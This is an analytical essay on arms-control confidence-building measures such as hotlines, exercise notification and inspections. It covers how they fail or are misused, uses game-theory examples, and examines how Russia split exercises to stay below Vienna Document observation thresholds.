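# How confidence-building measures fail or are misused, and how to assess the failures

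## What confidence-building measures are and what counts as failure

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are arrangements by which rival states share information about their armed forces, keep communication channels open or limit some military activities, so that fear and misjudgement do not push them into a war neither wants. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the best-known example. Others include advance notice of large exercises, yearly declarations of military data and demilitarised strips along a border. European documents since the mid-1980s call these arrangements "confidence- and security-building measures".

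Specialists disagree about what the term covers. UNODA, the disarmament office of the United Nations, includes any planned procedure that helps to prevent hostilities or build trust, even steps that one government takes alone. Fisher, in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, describes one camp that limits the term to formal agreements on military openness and another that also includes informal, economic and cultural contacts. Some measures are not made public. Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph (1993), in *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security*, mention a hotline that the intelligence services of Israel and Jordan set up in 1975, long before the two countries made peace. The narrower sense is more useful for studying failure because an outsider can check what the parties did against the terms of a written agreement, whereas it is often impossible to tell whether anyone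 broke a tacit understanding.

CBMs differ from arms control in the strict sense, which cuts or caps weapons. After the war in Bosnia, a 1996 agreement obliged the former enemies to destroy heavy weapons above agreed ceilings. They had eliminated more than 6,500 by November 1997, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). A CBM such as giving notice of an exercise does not require an army to give up any weapons. Darilek makes this point in *East–West Confidence-Building* about the first European measures, which were meant to increase openness and did not limit the size of armies. In practice, CBMs and arms control overlap. Arms treaties usually include data exchanges and inspections, and diplomats often hope that a modest CBM will make later cuts easier.

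Most CBMs belong to one of three kinds:

- **Information and notification.** Under a 1988 agreement the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the launch area and the area of impact.
- **Communication.** A hotline gives leaders or commanders a permanent link for emergencies, when ordinary diplomacy is too slow or has broken down.
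- **Limits on activity.** At Stockholm in 1986, European and North American states agreed not to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced them at least a year ahead.

Observers and inspectors can support any of these, by letting one side check what the other has told it.

### From the hotline to Stockholm

European armies were inviting foreign observers to their exercises before the First World War, but the modern practice grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The next year, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a direct communications link. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules to stop their warships harassing one another, for example by simulating attacks. The first package for conventional armies came with *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, in which 35 states agreed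 to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by 25,000 troops or more. Hosts could choose whether to invite observers, and no state had a right to inspect. Darilek writes that neither superpower was keen on these measures and that neutral and non-aligned states pushed them through. The much tougher Stockholm Document of 1986 doubled the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, made invitations compulsory for larger exercises and gave every state the right to demand an inspection. The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990, carries these rules forward.

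By then the idea had spread beyond Europe. In 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed general guidelines for CBMs in its *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions*. Krepon and colleagues could soon cite examples from South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. A UN expert group later recommended the same guidelines to states trying to prevent conflict in cyberspace.

### How the measures should work

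Suppose a state moves several divisions towards a border for an exercise. Its neighbour sees the troops but doesn't know why they are there. Military planners tend to prepare for the worst when they don't know the purpose of a deployment, so the neighbour calls up reserves. The first state did not expect this mobilisation and now has to work out what it is for. A CBM such as advance notice of the exercise should stop this sequence at the start, because the neighbour already knows the dates, the place and the rough numbers, and so has less reason to assume an attack. Fewer worst-case readings should in turn reduce inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side misreads the other or fails to foresee its reaction, although neither side chose the larger war.

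Misreading military activity can be dangerous. According to the OSCE, Soviet leaders in 1983 misread a large NATO exercise as possible cover for a nuclear first strike and raised their alert levels. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes a case from the Cuban missile crisis. The US Navy dropped depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface, not knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain took the explosions for something worse than a signal and had a nuclear torpedo made ready. He decided against firing, by some accounts only after consulting his officers.

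It is much harder to establish that CBMs prevent such episodes. States do use them. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, reports that the American centre for exchanging nuclear notifications handled about 24,000 of them under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. But that figure does not show how many misreadings the notifications corrected, or whether any of those misreadings would have mattered. Fisher is similarly careful about the end of the Cold War. She finds that nobody has settled whether the measures changed how each bloc saw the other, helped along a change already under way, or were largely irrelevant to it. Darilek is more confident and treats Europe as a success, chiefly because the early agreements broke through military secrecy and gave adversaries a recognised right to ask questions and expect answers.

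Better information removes a reason for war only if that reason was bad information. UNODA says that CBMs can succeed only where the states concerned "share a desire to avoid escalation or conflict". It adds that the number of CBMs a state has joined is unrelated to how secure it is.

This is a weaker condition than trust. In Fisher's account, the parties need some potential for limited cooperation, usually because both have come to find the present situation intolerable or too dangerous. They need not like each other, have equal forces or agree about who threatens whom. The Cold War blocs could meet this condition while remaining enemies, since each had good reason to fear a nuclear war that started by mistake. If one government wants a war, or profits from its neighbour's fear of one, the neighbour may learn a great deal from a notification without becoming safer.

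### Kinds of failure

When a crisis turns violent despite a CBM, "the measure failed" can mean several things, which call for different remedies.

A poorly designed measure fails even if every party keeps the rules, because the rules leave gaps or address the wrong risk. Under the Stockholm Document, for example, states had to announce most large exercises 42 days ahead, but they had to announce an alert, an exercise called without warning to the troops, only when it began. Darilek concludes that a government could still use big alerts to intimidate a neighbour in a crisis without breaking any rule. He also doubts that three inspections a year on any one country's territory were enough. Wolfgang Richter, a retired colonel and former military adviser to Germany's mission in Vienna, is less critical of the document in an article for the OSCE. He notes that states could not hold any exercise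 above 40,000 troops, alerts included, unless it was in the previous year's calendar. On that reading the gap was narrower than Darilek suggests, though an unannounced alert of 30,000 troops on a tense border would still be alarming.

Non-implementation means the parties do not carry out the agreed steps. For example, nobody answers the hotline, or a ministry never files its declaration. Krepon and colleagues found in 1993 that the two Koreas had negotiated a very ambitious set of measures and then implemented them poorly. More recently, the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) reports that participation is declining and implementation is uneven in several established measures. The board also judges that crisis channels and launch notifications still reduce the risk of miscalculation.

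Voluntary measures make these two failures hard to tell apart. Richter counts 72 large manoeuvres that states notified under the Helsinki rules between 1975 and 1986, of which foreign observers attended 47. He calls this limited and selective implementation, which is fair as a political judgement. But a host that invited nobody to the other 25 broke no obligation, because the Final Act left invitations to its discretion. The fault lies at least partly in the drafting, which the negotiators at Stockholm addressed by making invitations compulsory.

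Misuse means using a measure for a purpose opposed to its own, such as deception, coercion, delay or hostile intelligence gathering. After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Germany exchanged military liaison missions, ostensibly to improve relations among themselves. Darilek writes that all four used the missions to collect intelligence once the Cold War began.

He also classes the large Soviet exercises near Poland in 1981 as misuse, since Moscow staged them to frighten the Polish reform movement. This case is less clear because the exercises were certainly coercive, but an exercise is not itself a CBM. The Soviet Union misused the Helsinki measures only if it made its notices of the exercises part of the threat. Otherwise the episode counts as poor design, since the Final Act did not limit the size or timing of manoeuvres.

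Finally, a measure sometimes does everything its drafters intended, but war breaks out over a danger they never tried to address. If a hotline carries every call clearly and one of the leaders using it still decides to attack, the hotline has not failed. Critics may fairly say that such a measure was not enough, or that it gave false assurance by leading a state to lower its guard, but those complaints are different from saying that it failed.

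Some CBMs, however, are also meant to guard against deliberate attack. The Helsinki measures dealt mainly with misunderstanding, but the Stockholm negotiators also wanted to make surprise attack harder. They reasoned that an aggressor who kept obeying the rules would have to slow down or expose its preparations, while one who refused inspections would give a warning by doing so. Some analysts at the time thought a determined attacker could get through a few inspections undetected; others thought the chance of discovery was too high for an attacker to risk. If an attack had succeeded despite the inspections, it would have been fair to count it as a failure of the Stockholm rules, but not of the 1963 hotline. If the attacker had refused an inspection and the victim had ignored that warning, the rules would still have worked as intended.

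### Risk reduction frameworks

All of this depends on knowing which danger a measure was meant to reduce. A risk reduction framework identifies the routes to war or to the use of a weapon and matches measures to each. Wan's study offers a framework for nuclear weapons with four routes.

| Route to nuclear use | What it covers | Examples of matching measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Use in line with a state's declared policy, including its deliberate ambiguities | Pledges not to strike first; talks on doctrine |
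| Escalatory | Use that grows out of a crisis or a conventional war | Hotlines; notice of missile tests; exchanges of data on forces |
| Unauthorised | Use by rogue officers or non-state groups | Tighter physical and digital security |
| Accidental | Use through technical fault, human error or false alarm | Better safety features; more control for operators |

Most of the CBMs described so far belong in the escalatory row. They do much less to stop a government from using nuclear weapons because its doctrine calls for it, and almost nothing to prevent the theft of a warhead.

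Other schemes sort by type of measure instead. Opatowski's compendium, also from UNIDIR, groups a decade of official proposals under eight headings, from arms control to education. It shows what governments have asked for, but she does not set out to evaluate the proposals, so it does not show whether any of them would block a particular route to war. She finds that states have no common understanding of what nuclear risk reduction includes. Some regard it as an interim step towards disarmament, while others fear it will become a substitute. States also disagree about individual measures. Many want nuclear forces taken off high alert because this gives leaders more time to think in a crisis, but Wan notes the opposing view that it weakens deterrence and could tempt an adversary to strike first.

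Real incidents also don't always fit in one row. The submarine off Cuba looks like a case of escalation, but historians disagree about whether the captain needed an order from Moscow to fire. If he did, a launch would also have been unauthorised. The distinction affects which remedy to choose. By some accounts he could not reach his own General Staff, so a telephone line between the two capitals would probably not have helped. A surfacing signal that both navies had agreed on and submarine crews had learned before sailing might have helped.

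## Why a confidence-building measure can increase danger

A CBM is harmful, rather than merely ineffective, when it leaves at least one party in more danger than it would have faced without one, usually because a government has become less watchful or its rival bolder. In the mid-1990s, when governments were introducing European measures in other regions, Desjardins argued in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (2004; first published in 1996) that supporters had oversold the idea. In a passage that Fisher quotes, she complained that specialists were relabelling ordinary diplomacy as CBMs and that the aim was drifting from military security towards cooperation, so that states might develop the process at the expense of their security. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) argues more broadly that American arms control rests on myths that opponents can exploit.

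Theorists of bargaining and signalling have worked out more exactly how a well-meant measure could do harm, and what would prevent it.

### Assurances that cost nothing

When an army gathers near a border, its government may announce that this is only an exercise. A government with no plan to attack will say so, and so will most governments that do have one. Russia described the forces it assembled around Ukraine in early 2022 as exercising. Such an announcement is cheap talk, a statement that a hostile state can make as easily as a peaceful one, so it reveals little about whether the state plans to attack.

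Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* proves a result of this kind. In its model, state A can seize part of what it disputes with state B, and B then either accepts the loss or fights. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. Before A moves, B may announce which interests it would fight for. If A took less whenever B sounded tough, every B would sound tough, whatever it meant to do, so A learns nothing from the announcement. Unless A picks its demands at random, it demands the same whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent. The same reasoning applies to a state that hides an attack by exaggerating its harmlessness, because every attacker would issue soothing statements if they made neighbours relax.

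A listener who reasons this way is not harmed, because the announcement barely changes its beliefs. The danger is in giving the announcement more weight than it deserves. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much difference that can make.

A government sees a build-up across the border and puts the chance of an attack at 20%. Of 1,000 such build-ups, 200 would lead to an attack and 800 would not. If attackers declare "only an exercise" 90% of the time and peaceful states do so 95% of the time, attackers would issue 180 declarations and peaceful states 760. Attackers would then account for 180 of the 940 declarations, or about 19%, so a declaration should lower the government's estimate by about one percentage point.

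Suppose another observer wrongly believes that attackers make this declaration only 30% of the time. It expects 60 declarations from attackers and the same 760 from peaceful states, so its estimate falls to about 7%. If both observers would call up reserves at any risk above 10%, only the first would do so, even though both have the same evidence. The mistake matters mainly in a crisis. If the starting estimate had been 1%, as it might be for a routine autumn manoeuvre, the same error would have lowered it to about 0.3%, and neither observer would have mobilised anyway.

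An inspection is a much better test. Suppose peaceful states refuse inspections 10% of the time, perhaps to protect secret equipment, and attackers refuse them 80% of the time. Each row of the table starts again from the 20% estimate.

| What the neighbour observes | Cases among 200 attackers | Cases among 800 peaceful states | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an exercise" | 180 | 760 | 19% |
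| No declaration | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Inspection accepted | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Inspection refused | 160 | 80 | 67% |

A refusal more than triples the estimate, which is the kind of warning the Stockholm negotiators relied on. The strength of that warning depends on how often peaceful states refuse. If they refused 40% of the time, they would account for 320 refusals, and the estimate would rise only to 33%. This is a good reason to make inspections compulsory and routine, so that peaceful states rarely refuse and a refusal is a strong warning.

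There are also arguments for the bare declaration. Fearon notes that his result changes if states meet often enough in similar situations to build a reputation. An army that has announced dozens of exercises and ended each on the stated day has a reputation that a false notice would damage. Detail also helps, because a notice that gives dates, places and troop numbers can be proved false in ways that a general assurance cannot. If troops are still in the field a week after the stated end date, the neighbour can see that the notice was wrong.

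Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even cheap talk can change what states believe about each other's intentions. Besides fighting or backing down, a threatened state in his model can arm, find new allies or strike first. Making a threat may therefore be risky because it can provoke any of these responses, which helps to explain why threats can be informative. The model does much less to explain why announcing that an exercise is harmless would be informative, because an attacker makes that announcement precisely so that nobody will respond.

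Officials can also trust equipment too much. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, cites a 1991 warning by the strategist Desmond Ball that the Washington-Moscow hotline could not survive a nuclear exchange. Engineers have modernised the link since then, but Miller finds similar doubts in recent work on nuclear communications. A government that expected to use the hotline to stop a nuclear war that had already begun might find that it no longer worked.

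### What makes a reassurance believable

The obvious remedy is a costly signal, an act that would be harder or more expensive for a hostile state than for a peaceful one. Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern theory of arms control, gives old examples in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005; first published in 1960): despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Schelling thought American and Soviet negotiators would do better to admit their distrust than to hide it.

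Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, sets out when such signals work. Trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a version of his model with simple payoffs. Two states meet twice, and each time both choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the main, second round the payoffs are as follows:

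| Outcome for a state | Peaceful state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The first round has the same payoffs, multiplied by a factor that sets how important the round is. Each state knows only its own type, and its "trust" is the probability it assigns to the other being peaceful. If trust is *t*, a peaceful state expects 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating in the main round and *t* from defecting, so it should cooperate only if *t* is above one half. A hostile state gains if it can raise its rival's trust above that level.

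When little is at stake in the first round, a hostile state will give up a small gain by cooperating in order to exploit the other side later. When a great deal is at stake, even peaceful states are too frightened to cooperate. Between these extremes is a range of stakes at which only peaceful states cooperate, so cooperation is convincing. With one set of payoffs, if trust starts at 25%, the range runs from half the value of the main round to its full value. If trust starts at 10%, the range shrinks to between one fifth and one quarter of that value, but it never disappears. Kydd can therefore answer the "offensive realists", scholars who hold that states must always assume the worst of each other. But real negotiators would have to set the stakes within a narrow range without knowing any of these numbers.

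The model casts doubt on the common advice to begin with small, easy measures. A hostile government can attend a yearly seminar on military doctrine without changing its plans, so its attendance reveals very little about its intentions. Short-notice inspections, by contrast, hinder an attacker. A 1983 NATO policy paper, reproduced in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (Hughes, 2024), already contained the Stockholm negotiators' aim of hampering a surprise attack.

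Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. The signals worked in the predicted direction, and peaceful players recognised one another best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, and low initial trust did more damage than in Kydd's model. Even the best signals left players quite unsure of each other. So participants gave strong evidence too little weight, which is the opposite of the mistake behind false assurance. The experiment does not show how they would have treated weak evidence such as talk, because the players could not talk to each other.

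Costly signals have their own dangers. Fearon points out that mobilising troops shows resolve because it risks war, and sometimes war follows. Gestures of restraint can also backfire. In *Costly Signals*, Kemp discusses possible steps between Russia and Ukraine and warns that a unilateral concession can look like weakness and invite exploitation if its sender has not explained it clearly. He recommends announcing the concession together with the response expected in return. If the rival then does nothing, it damages its own reputation and the sender learns something about it, but the sender may have given up something it needed.

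### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk because a measure seems to limit the consequences. A navy might shadow foreign warships more closely once the two governments have a hotline, assuming that a call will be made before a collision turns into a battle. Chinese officials have made roughly this objection to American proposals, comparing them to seatbelts for drivers who speed.

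A measure that makes each encounter safer can still increase danger if it leads commanders to take more risks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 dangerous encounters happen in a decade and each has a 10% chance of escalating. On average, ten will escalate. A new measure cuts the chance to 6%, so the expected number falls to six. If commanders respond by taking more risks and encounters become more frequent, the benefit shrinks. Once encounters rise by more than two thirds, to above about 167, more than ten are expected to escalate and the two sides are worse off than before. With a weaker measure that cut the chance only to 8%, a rise of a quarter would be enough to cancel the gain.

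This calculation treats every escalation as equally bad. If commanders also became rougher in each encounter, the measure could become harmful well before the number of encounters had risen by two thirds. But a rise of 20 or 30% would preserve most of the stronger measure's benefit, so evidence that commanders have become somewhat bolder would not be enough reason to condemn it.

A hotline probably leads commanders to take only modestly more risk. A commander who relies on it still faces a 6% chance of escalation each time, and his own ships are in danger. Leaders also can't be certain that anyone will answer. Moral hazard should be worst where one government benefits from a provocation and expects the other to calm things down. The choice of measure matters in that case. A hotline tempts governments to allow dangerous manoeuvres because it softens the consequences. Rules like those in the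 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement forbid the manoeuvres themselves, so a captain who obeys them can't take the extra risk.

### Openness that exposes weakness or hostility

Sharing military information with a neighbour may tempt it to attack instead of reassuring it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Aftergood (2006) reviews a book on global transparency by the political scientist Kristin Lord, who writes that information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak".

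The same information can help both a defender and an attacker. In 1960, Schelling asked whether reconnaissance satellites would mainly warn the potential victim of an attack or mainly supply targets to the side that struck first. He thought the answer might change within a year of an agreement, turning a "friendly warning satellite" into a targeting aid. He also worried that a network of warning systems built for mutual reassurance could produce too many false alarms.

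But secrecy about strength can itself cause wars. In another of Fearon's examples, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20. If both are sure they would win, each expects to make $80 by fighting, and no division can give them both that much. If they share their military information and agree that the odds are even, each expects only $30 from war, and any split that gives both at least $30 is better than fighting.

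The result is worse for the weaker state when openness reveals that the other side would win 80% of the time. War is then worth $60 to the stronger state and nothing to the weaker. A peaceful division still exists, but the weaker state can't hope for more than $40 of the $100. Disclosure makes peace possible but worsens the terms for the weaker state, which therefore has a motive for keeping secrets. Fearon adds that a state may also keep secrets because disclosure may spoil its own chances of a successful first strike. Disclosure becomes dangerous when it does more than correct the estimates, for instance when the stronger side learns where to strike and so improves its odds.

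Openness may also confirm that a rival is hostile, or make it look more hostile than it is. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, Finel and Lord examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four led to war. Finel and Lord found that transparency often made the crises worse. Its effect was unclear for the First World War, and in one crisis a lack of transparency seems to have helped ease tensions.

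One of their examples is the 1967 crisis between Israel and Egypt. Israel's press and politics were open to outsiders, so President Nasser of Egypt could read belligerent statements by Israeli leaders alongside reports of a divided public. With so much material to choose from, he found support for what he already believed and concluded that he could safely drag out the crisis for political gain. In 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over territory on the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasized threats and downplayed conciliatory remarks. Officials kept talking in secret, and the two countries avoided war because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

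These cases are weaker evidence against CBMs than they first seem. Finel and Lord define transparency as any condition in which the public or other outsiders can learn about a government's preferences, intentions and capabilities (quoted in Comor 2002, a review of their later edited book, *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*). A noisy free press meets that definition, but it is very different from an official notice stating that 12,000 troops will exercise in a named area until Friday. Such a notice might have helped Nasser, who needed to distinguish Israeli policy from Israeli debate. A study of crises will also miss disputes that openness settled before they became crises. Lord herself thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance, though not an easy route to peace.

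Direct communication can convey hostility just as efficiently. Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages during the 1967 war, and Miller describes President Johnson using them to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he too wanted a ceasefire. On 10 June Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about Israeli operations in Syria was wrong. He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Four years later, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger had a message sent to Moscow on the hotline "to keep up the pressure", as he put it in his memoirs.

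Miller concludes that a hotline's effect depends on what leaders send through it, but he still regards it as insurance worth having. Kosygin's threat may not have done harm, since an unwelcome message that arrives in time may be what a government needs. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. If the German leaders could have believed the answers, they might have avoided the war. The 1967 crisis eased partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights that day and was ready to stop, so the episode doesn't show whether the hotline threats made the outcome more or less likely.

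### Limits that bind one side more than the other

A rule that is identical for both parties can still restrict one more than the other. If two states both promise to keep armoured units 50 kilometres from the border, a country 100 kilometres deep gives up half its defensive space, while a country with a vast interior gives up very little. The smaller country may then have to plan to mobilise rapidly or strike first, which makes the border less stable than before.

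Schelling saw this as a general difficulty with narrow measures. To judge whether a scheme will make war less likely, analysts have to study its parts separately, but a small part is more likely to favour one side. In the nuclear test talks of his day, Americans argued more about whether a ban on small tests alone would serve their interests than about whether a ban on all tests would. He suggested combining more measures in one package, so that their biases would tend to cancel out and the shared gain would outweigh either side's advantage.

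Negotiators often seek the bias on purpose. The objectives in the 1983 NATO paper included reducing the risks from the Warsaw Pact's superiority in conventional forces and making it harder for Eastern countries to keep secrets. Hughes concludes that competitive bargaining over the terms kept the European measures from providing full transparency. He also describes complaints in 1989 that Soviet units on exercise used special names instead of their normal peacetime designations, which made it hard for observers to identify them.

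Unequal effects can be justified. If one side is much better placed to launch a surprise attack, a rule that hampers surprise attacks should constrain that side more. Schelling thought a state could gain by giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise if its adversary did the same, because the advantage of striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it. The test is whether the limit mainly takes away one party's means of attack or its means of defence and warning. New weapons can change the answer, and Hughes faults the European regime for failing to adjust as technology altered what counted as a nearby threat.

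### Talks that buy time or replace harder bargaining

A government that expects to be stronger in a year has good reason to negotiate now. Talks on a confidence-building measure suit it well because they look constructive and require little of it while they last. The other side may postpone its own preparations to avoid disrupting the talks.

The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 shows the difficulty. While it was in force, Schelling noted that the nuclear powers had stopped testing without any formal agreement, apparently because each expected the others to resume if it did. He took this as a hopeful sign that arms control could be informal. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, while negotiations for a permanent ban were still open. Since a test series takes months to prepare, it must have been preparing during the talks. However, the same powers signed a treaty in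 1963 banning all but underground tests, so the talks were not useless.

Even sincere talks take up officials' attention. Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* concludes that CBMs take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing rivalries and can fail in the same ways, but produce far fewer substantial results. If this is right, a government that chooses a CBM because it looks easy may spend years on a notification scheme without settling its border dispute. It may also be able to tell its public that it is doing something about the dispute.

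The hotline is an exception to her claim about effort. The United States proposed it in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed in June, after years of fruitless talks on larger matters. The hotline did not displace work on those matters either. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, holds that CBMs played an essential part in improving East-West relations but took second place to formal arms control throughout the Cold War. They became the main tool for preventing accidental war in troubled regions only after the Soviet collapse. The risk of substitution is therefore probably greater in those regions than it was between the superpowers.

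A critic who claims that a CBM has displaced a settlement has to show that the parties could have reached one. Fisher draws on the idea that conflicts "ripen". Richard Haass, one of the writers she cites, lists four conditions for an accord: both sides prefer one to none, their leaders can agree, the compromise is acceptable at home, and they share an approach to negotiating. Settling for a modest measure could be a serious loss if these conditions exist, but if they are missing, a measure that delays the next war may be all that is available.

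### Possible harm and usual harm

The models and cases show that a CBM can make war more likely, even when one party adopts it in good faith, but not that this usually happens. Kydd's model shows what a hostile state would do under certain payoffs, but does not estimate how many states are hostile. Finel and Lord's seven crises are too few, and too unlike a negotiated notification scheme, to show how often CBMs increase danger, and the successes are also hard to count.

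The limited evidence on false assurance suggests that it may be fairly uncommon. Hughes finds little sign that the Cold War measures persuaded either bloc of the other's good intentions, so they are unlikely to have made either bloc relax its guard. But even if false assurance is rare, a government that wrongly relaxes once, at the start of a real attack, could lose more than it had gained from decades of punctual notifications.

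## Exercise notification in Europe and the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Europe is the only region that has built an integrated system of conventional arms control, and by 2021 most of that system had stopped working. Russia no longer complied with the 1990 treaty limiting tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. In November 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, under which members photograph one another's territory from the air, and Russia left in 2021. According to the University of Turku's *Enhancing military confidence between NATO and Russia*, the flights had been especially useful to smaller European states, which have few reconnaissance satellites and could use the pictures in diplomacy. The Vienna Document, which Davis calls "the last pillar standing" in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February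 2022 with forces it had said were on exercise.

### How the Vienna Document works

OSCE states adopted the first version of the Vienna Document in 1990 and the current one in 2011. The commitments are political, so no court can enforce them. By 15 November each year, every state sends the others a calendar of the larger exercises it plans for the coming year. By 15 December, it sends them an account of its forces, including organisation, manpower and major weapons.

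Closer to the date, a state must give at least 42 days' notice of any exercise that reaches a figure in the middle column of the table below. If the exercise also reaches a figure in the right-hand column, the host must invite observers from the other states.

| Forces taking part | Notice required from | Observers required from |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
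| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers | 250 | 250 |

For landings from the sea and for helicopter or parachute assaults, hosts must invite observers once 3,500 troops take part.

States can check what they have been told by sending inspectors to look at military activity in a particular area, or by making an evaluation visit to a unit to compare it with the annual data. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), no state has to accept more than three inspections or 15 evaluation visits a year. The inspection limit, which is the same for Russia as for Luxembourg, is the one Darilek thought too low under the Stockholm rules.

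Under Chapter III of the document, a state worried about another's unusual military activity can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting between the two, open to other interested states. Either of the two can then ask for a joint session of the Permanent Council and the Forum for Security Co-operation, where OSCE states take most of their decisions. If the state in question stays away, the others meet without it, and the procedure includes no stronger measure.

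The rules cover Europe as far east as the Ural Mountains. They apply mainly to land forces, so purely naval or air exercises usually fall outside them. Troops are counted together only if they are part of a single activity under a single operational command.

Research on the Helsinki and Stockholm measures, from which the Vienna Document descends, gives little reason to expect such rules to create trust. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* found few signs that the measures had persuaded either bloc of the other's good intentions. It partly blames negotiators for failing to distinguish "confidence" from "security", which led governments to concentrate on what the other side's army could do and pay less attention to what its leaders intended. Schaller (2020) is more sympathetic in *No Fair-Weather Instrument*. He thinks the measures do build trust, but often among the wrong people, because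 the effects rarely reach beyond a fairly small community of arms control specialists. The inspectors who get on well with their Russian counterparts have no say in whether Russia goes to war.

The rules do give governments a standard for judging one another. *Undermining a measure of confidence*, a study of how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian exercises between 1980 and 2017, finds that apparent breaches of the rules affected how threatened the alliance felt more than the size of the exercises did. The rules may therefore be more useful for warning governments of a problem than for reassuring them.

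### Large exercises in small pieces

A state can avoid the thresholds by dividing an exercise. Three exercises of 8,000 troops each require no notice, although together they involve nearly twice the number at which observers must be invited. *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary by the Russian military specialist Igor Sutyagin for RUSI, a London defence institute, describes how Russia did this in 2009 by presenting a single autumn exercise, Osen-2009, as three: Zapad-2009, Ladoga-2009 and Kavkaz-2009.

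Russia holds a large exercise each year in a different part of the country, and Zapad ("West") is the best known. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the observation threshold. About 10,200 of them were to exercise in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia, and Russia gave no notice, citing the small size of its own share. An article NATO published that December put the real number at 60,000 to 70,000, most of them on Russian territory.

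The table compares Russia's announced figures for several exercises with outside estimates. Some of the estimates come from *Use and abuse of international law* (Lehti 2023), a study by a legal adviser to the Finnish Defence Forces.

| Exercise | Announced by Russia | NATO article's estimate | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2008 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 (RUSI, from later Russian sources) |
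| Zapad-2009 | 11,900 | 13,000 | – |
| Zapad-2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 | Up to three times the notified number (Lehti) |
| Vostok-2014, in the Far East | 100,000 | 155,000 | – |
| Kavkaz-2016 | 12,500 | 120,000 | 222,000 (RUSI, from a later Russian statement) |
| Zapad-2017 | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 | 65,000–70,000 (RUSI) |

These estimates are much less reliable than they look. The highest figure for Zapad-2013 is more than twice what Lehti's multiple would give. The 40,000 for Kavkaz-2008 matches the number of troops that entered Georgia a few days after the exercise, so it may be a count of the invasion force. RUSI's total for Zapad-2017 is at least 11,000 higher than the sum of its parts. Sutyagin starts from the 12,700 declared troops and adds 19,000 to 20,000 airborne troops, 11,700 from the Baltic Fleet's land units and 9,800 from the Northern Fleet's, which comes to about 54,000. Even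 that sum assumes that every unit took part at full strength. He was also writing as the exercise began, before anyone could have watched it.

The pattern in Russia's own figures is better evidence. East of the Urals, where the Vienna Document does not apply, Russia announced 100,000 troops for Vostok-2014. In the west, it announced slightly fewer than 13,000 year after year. Lehti finds the same contrast within a single exercise, Tsentr-2019, for which Russia announced 128,000 troops outside its Western Military District and just under the threshold inside it. This is hard to explain except as a deliberate effort to keep observers out.

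Russia broke the rules if one headquarters ran all the parts of Zapad-2017, but if they really had separate commanders, dividing them was lawful and only exploited a badly drafted rule. NATO's spokesperson said that the activities were a single strategic exercise. General Salyukov, who commanded the Russian army, came close to agreeing when he told the news agency TASS afterwards that Russia had "displayed only part of the exercise". Another Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, had said in 2008 that the official figures for Kavkaz were too low and that the purpose was to avoid inviting international observers. These remarks suggest a breach, at least in some years. The rule was also badly designed, because outsiders cannot check a foreign army's chain of command.

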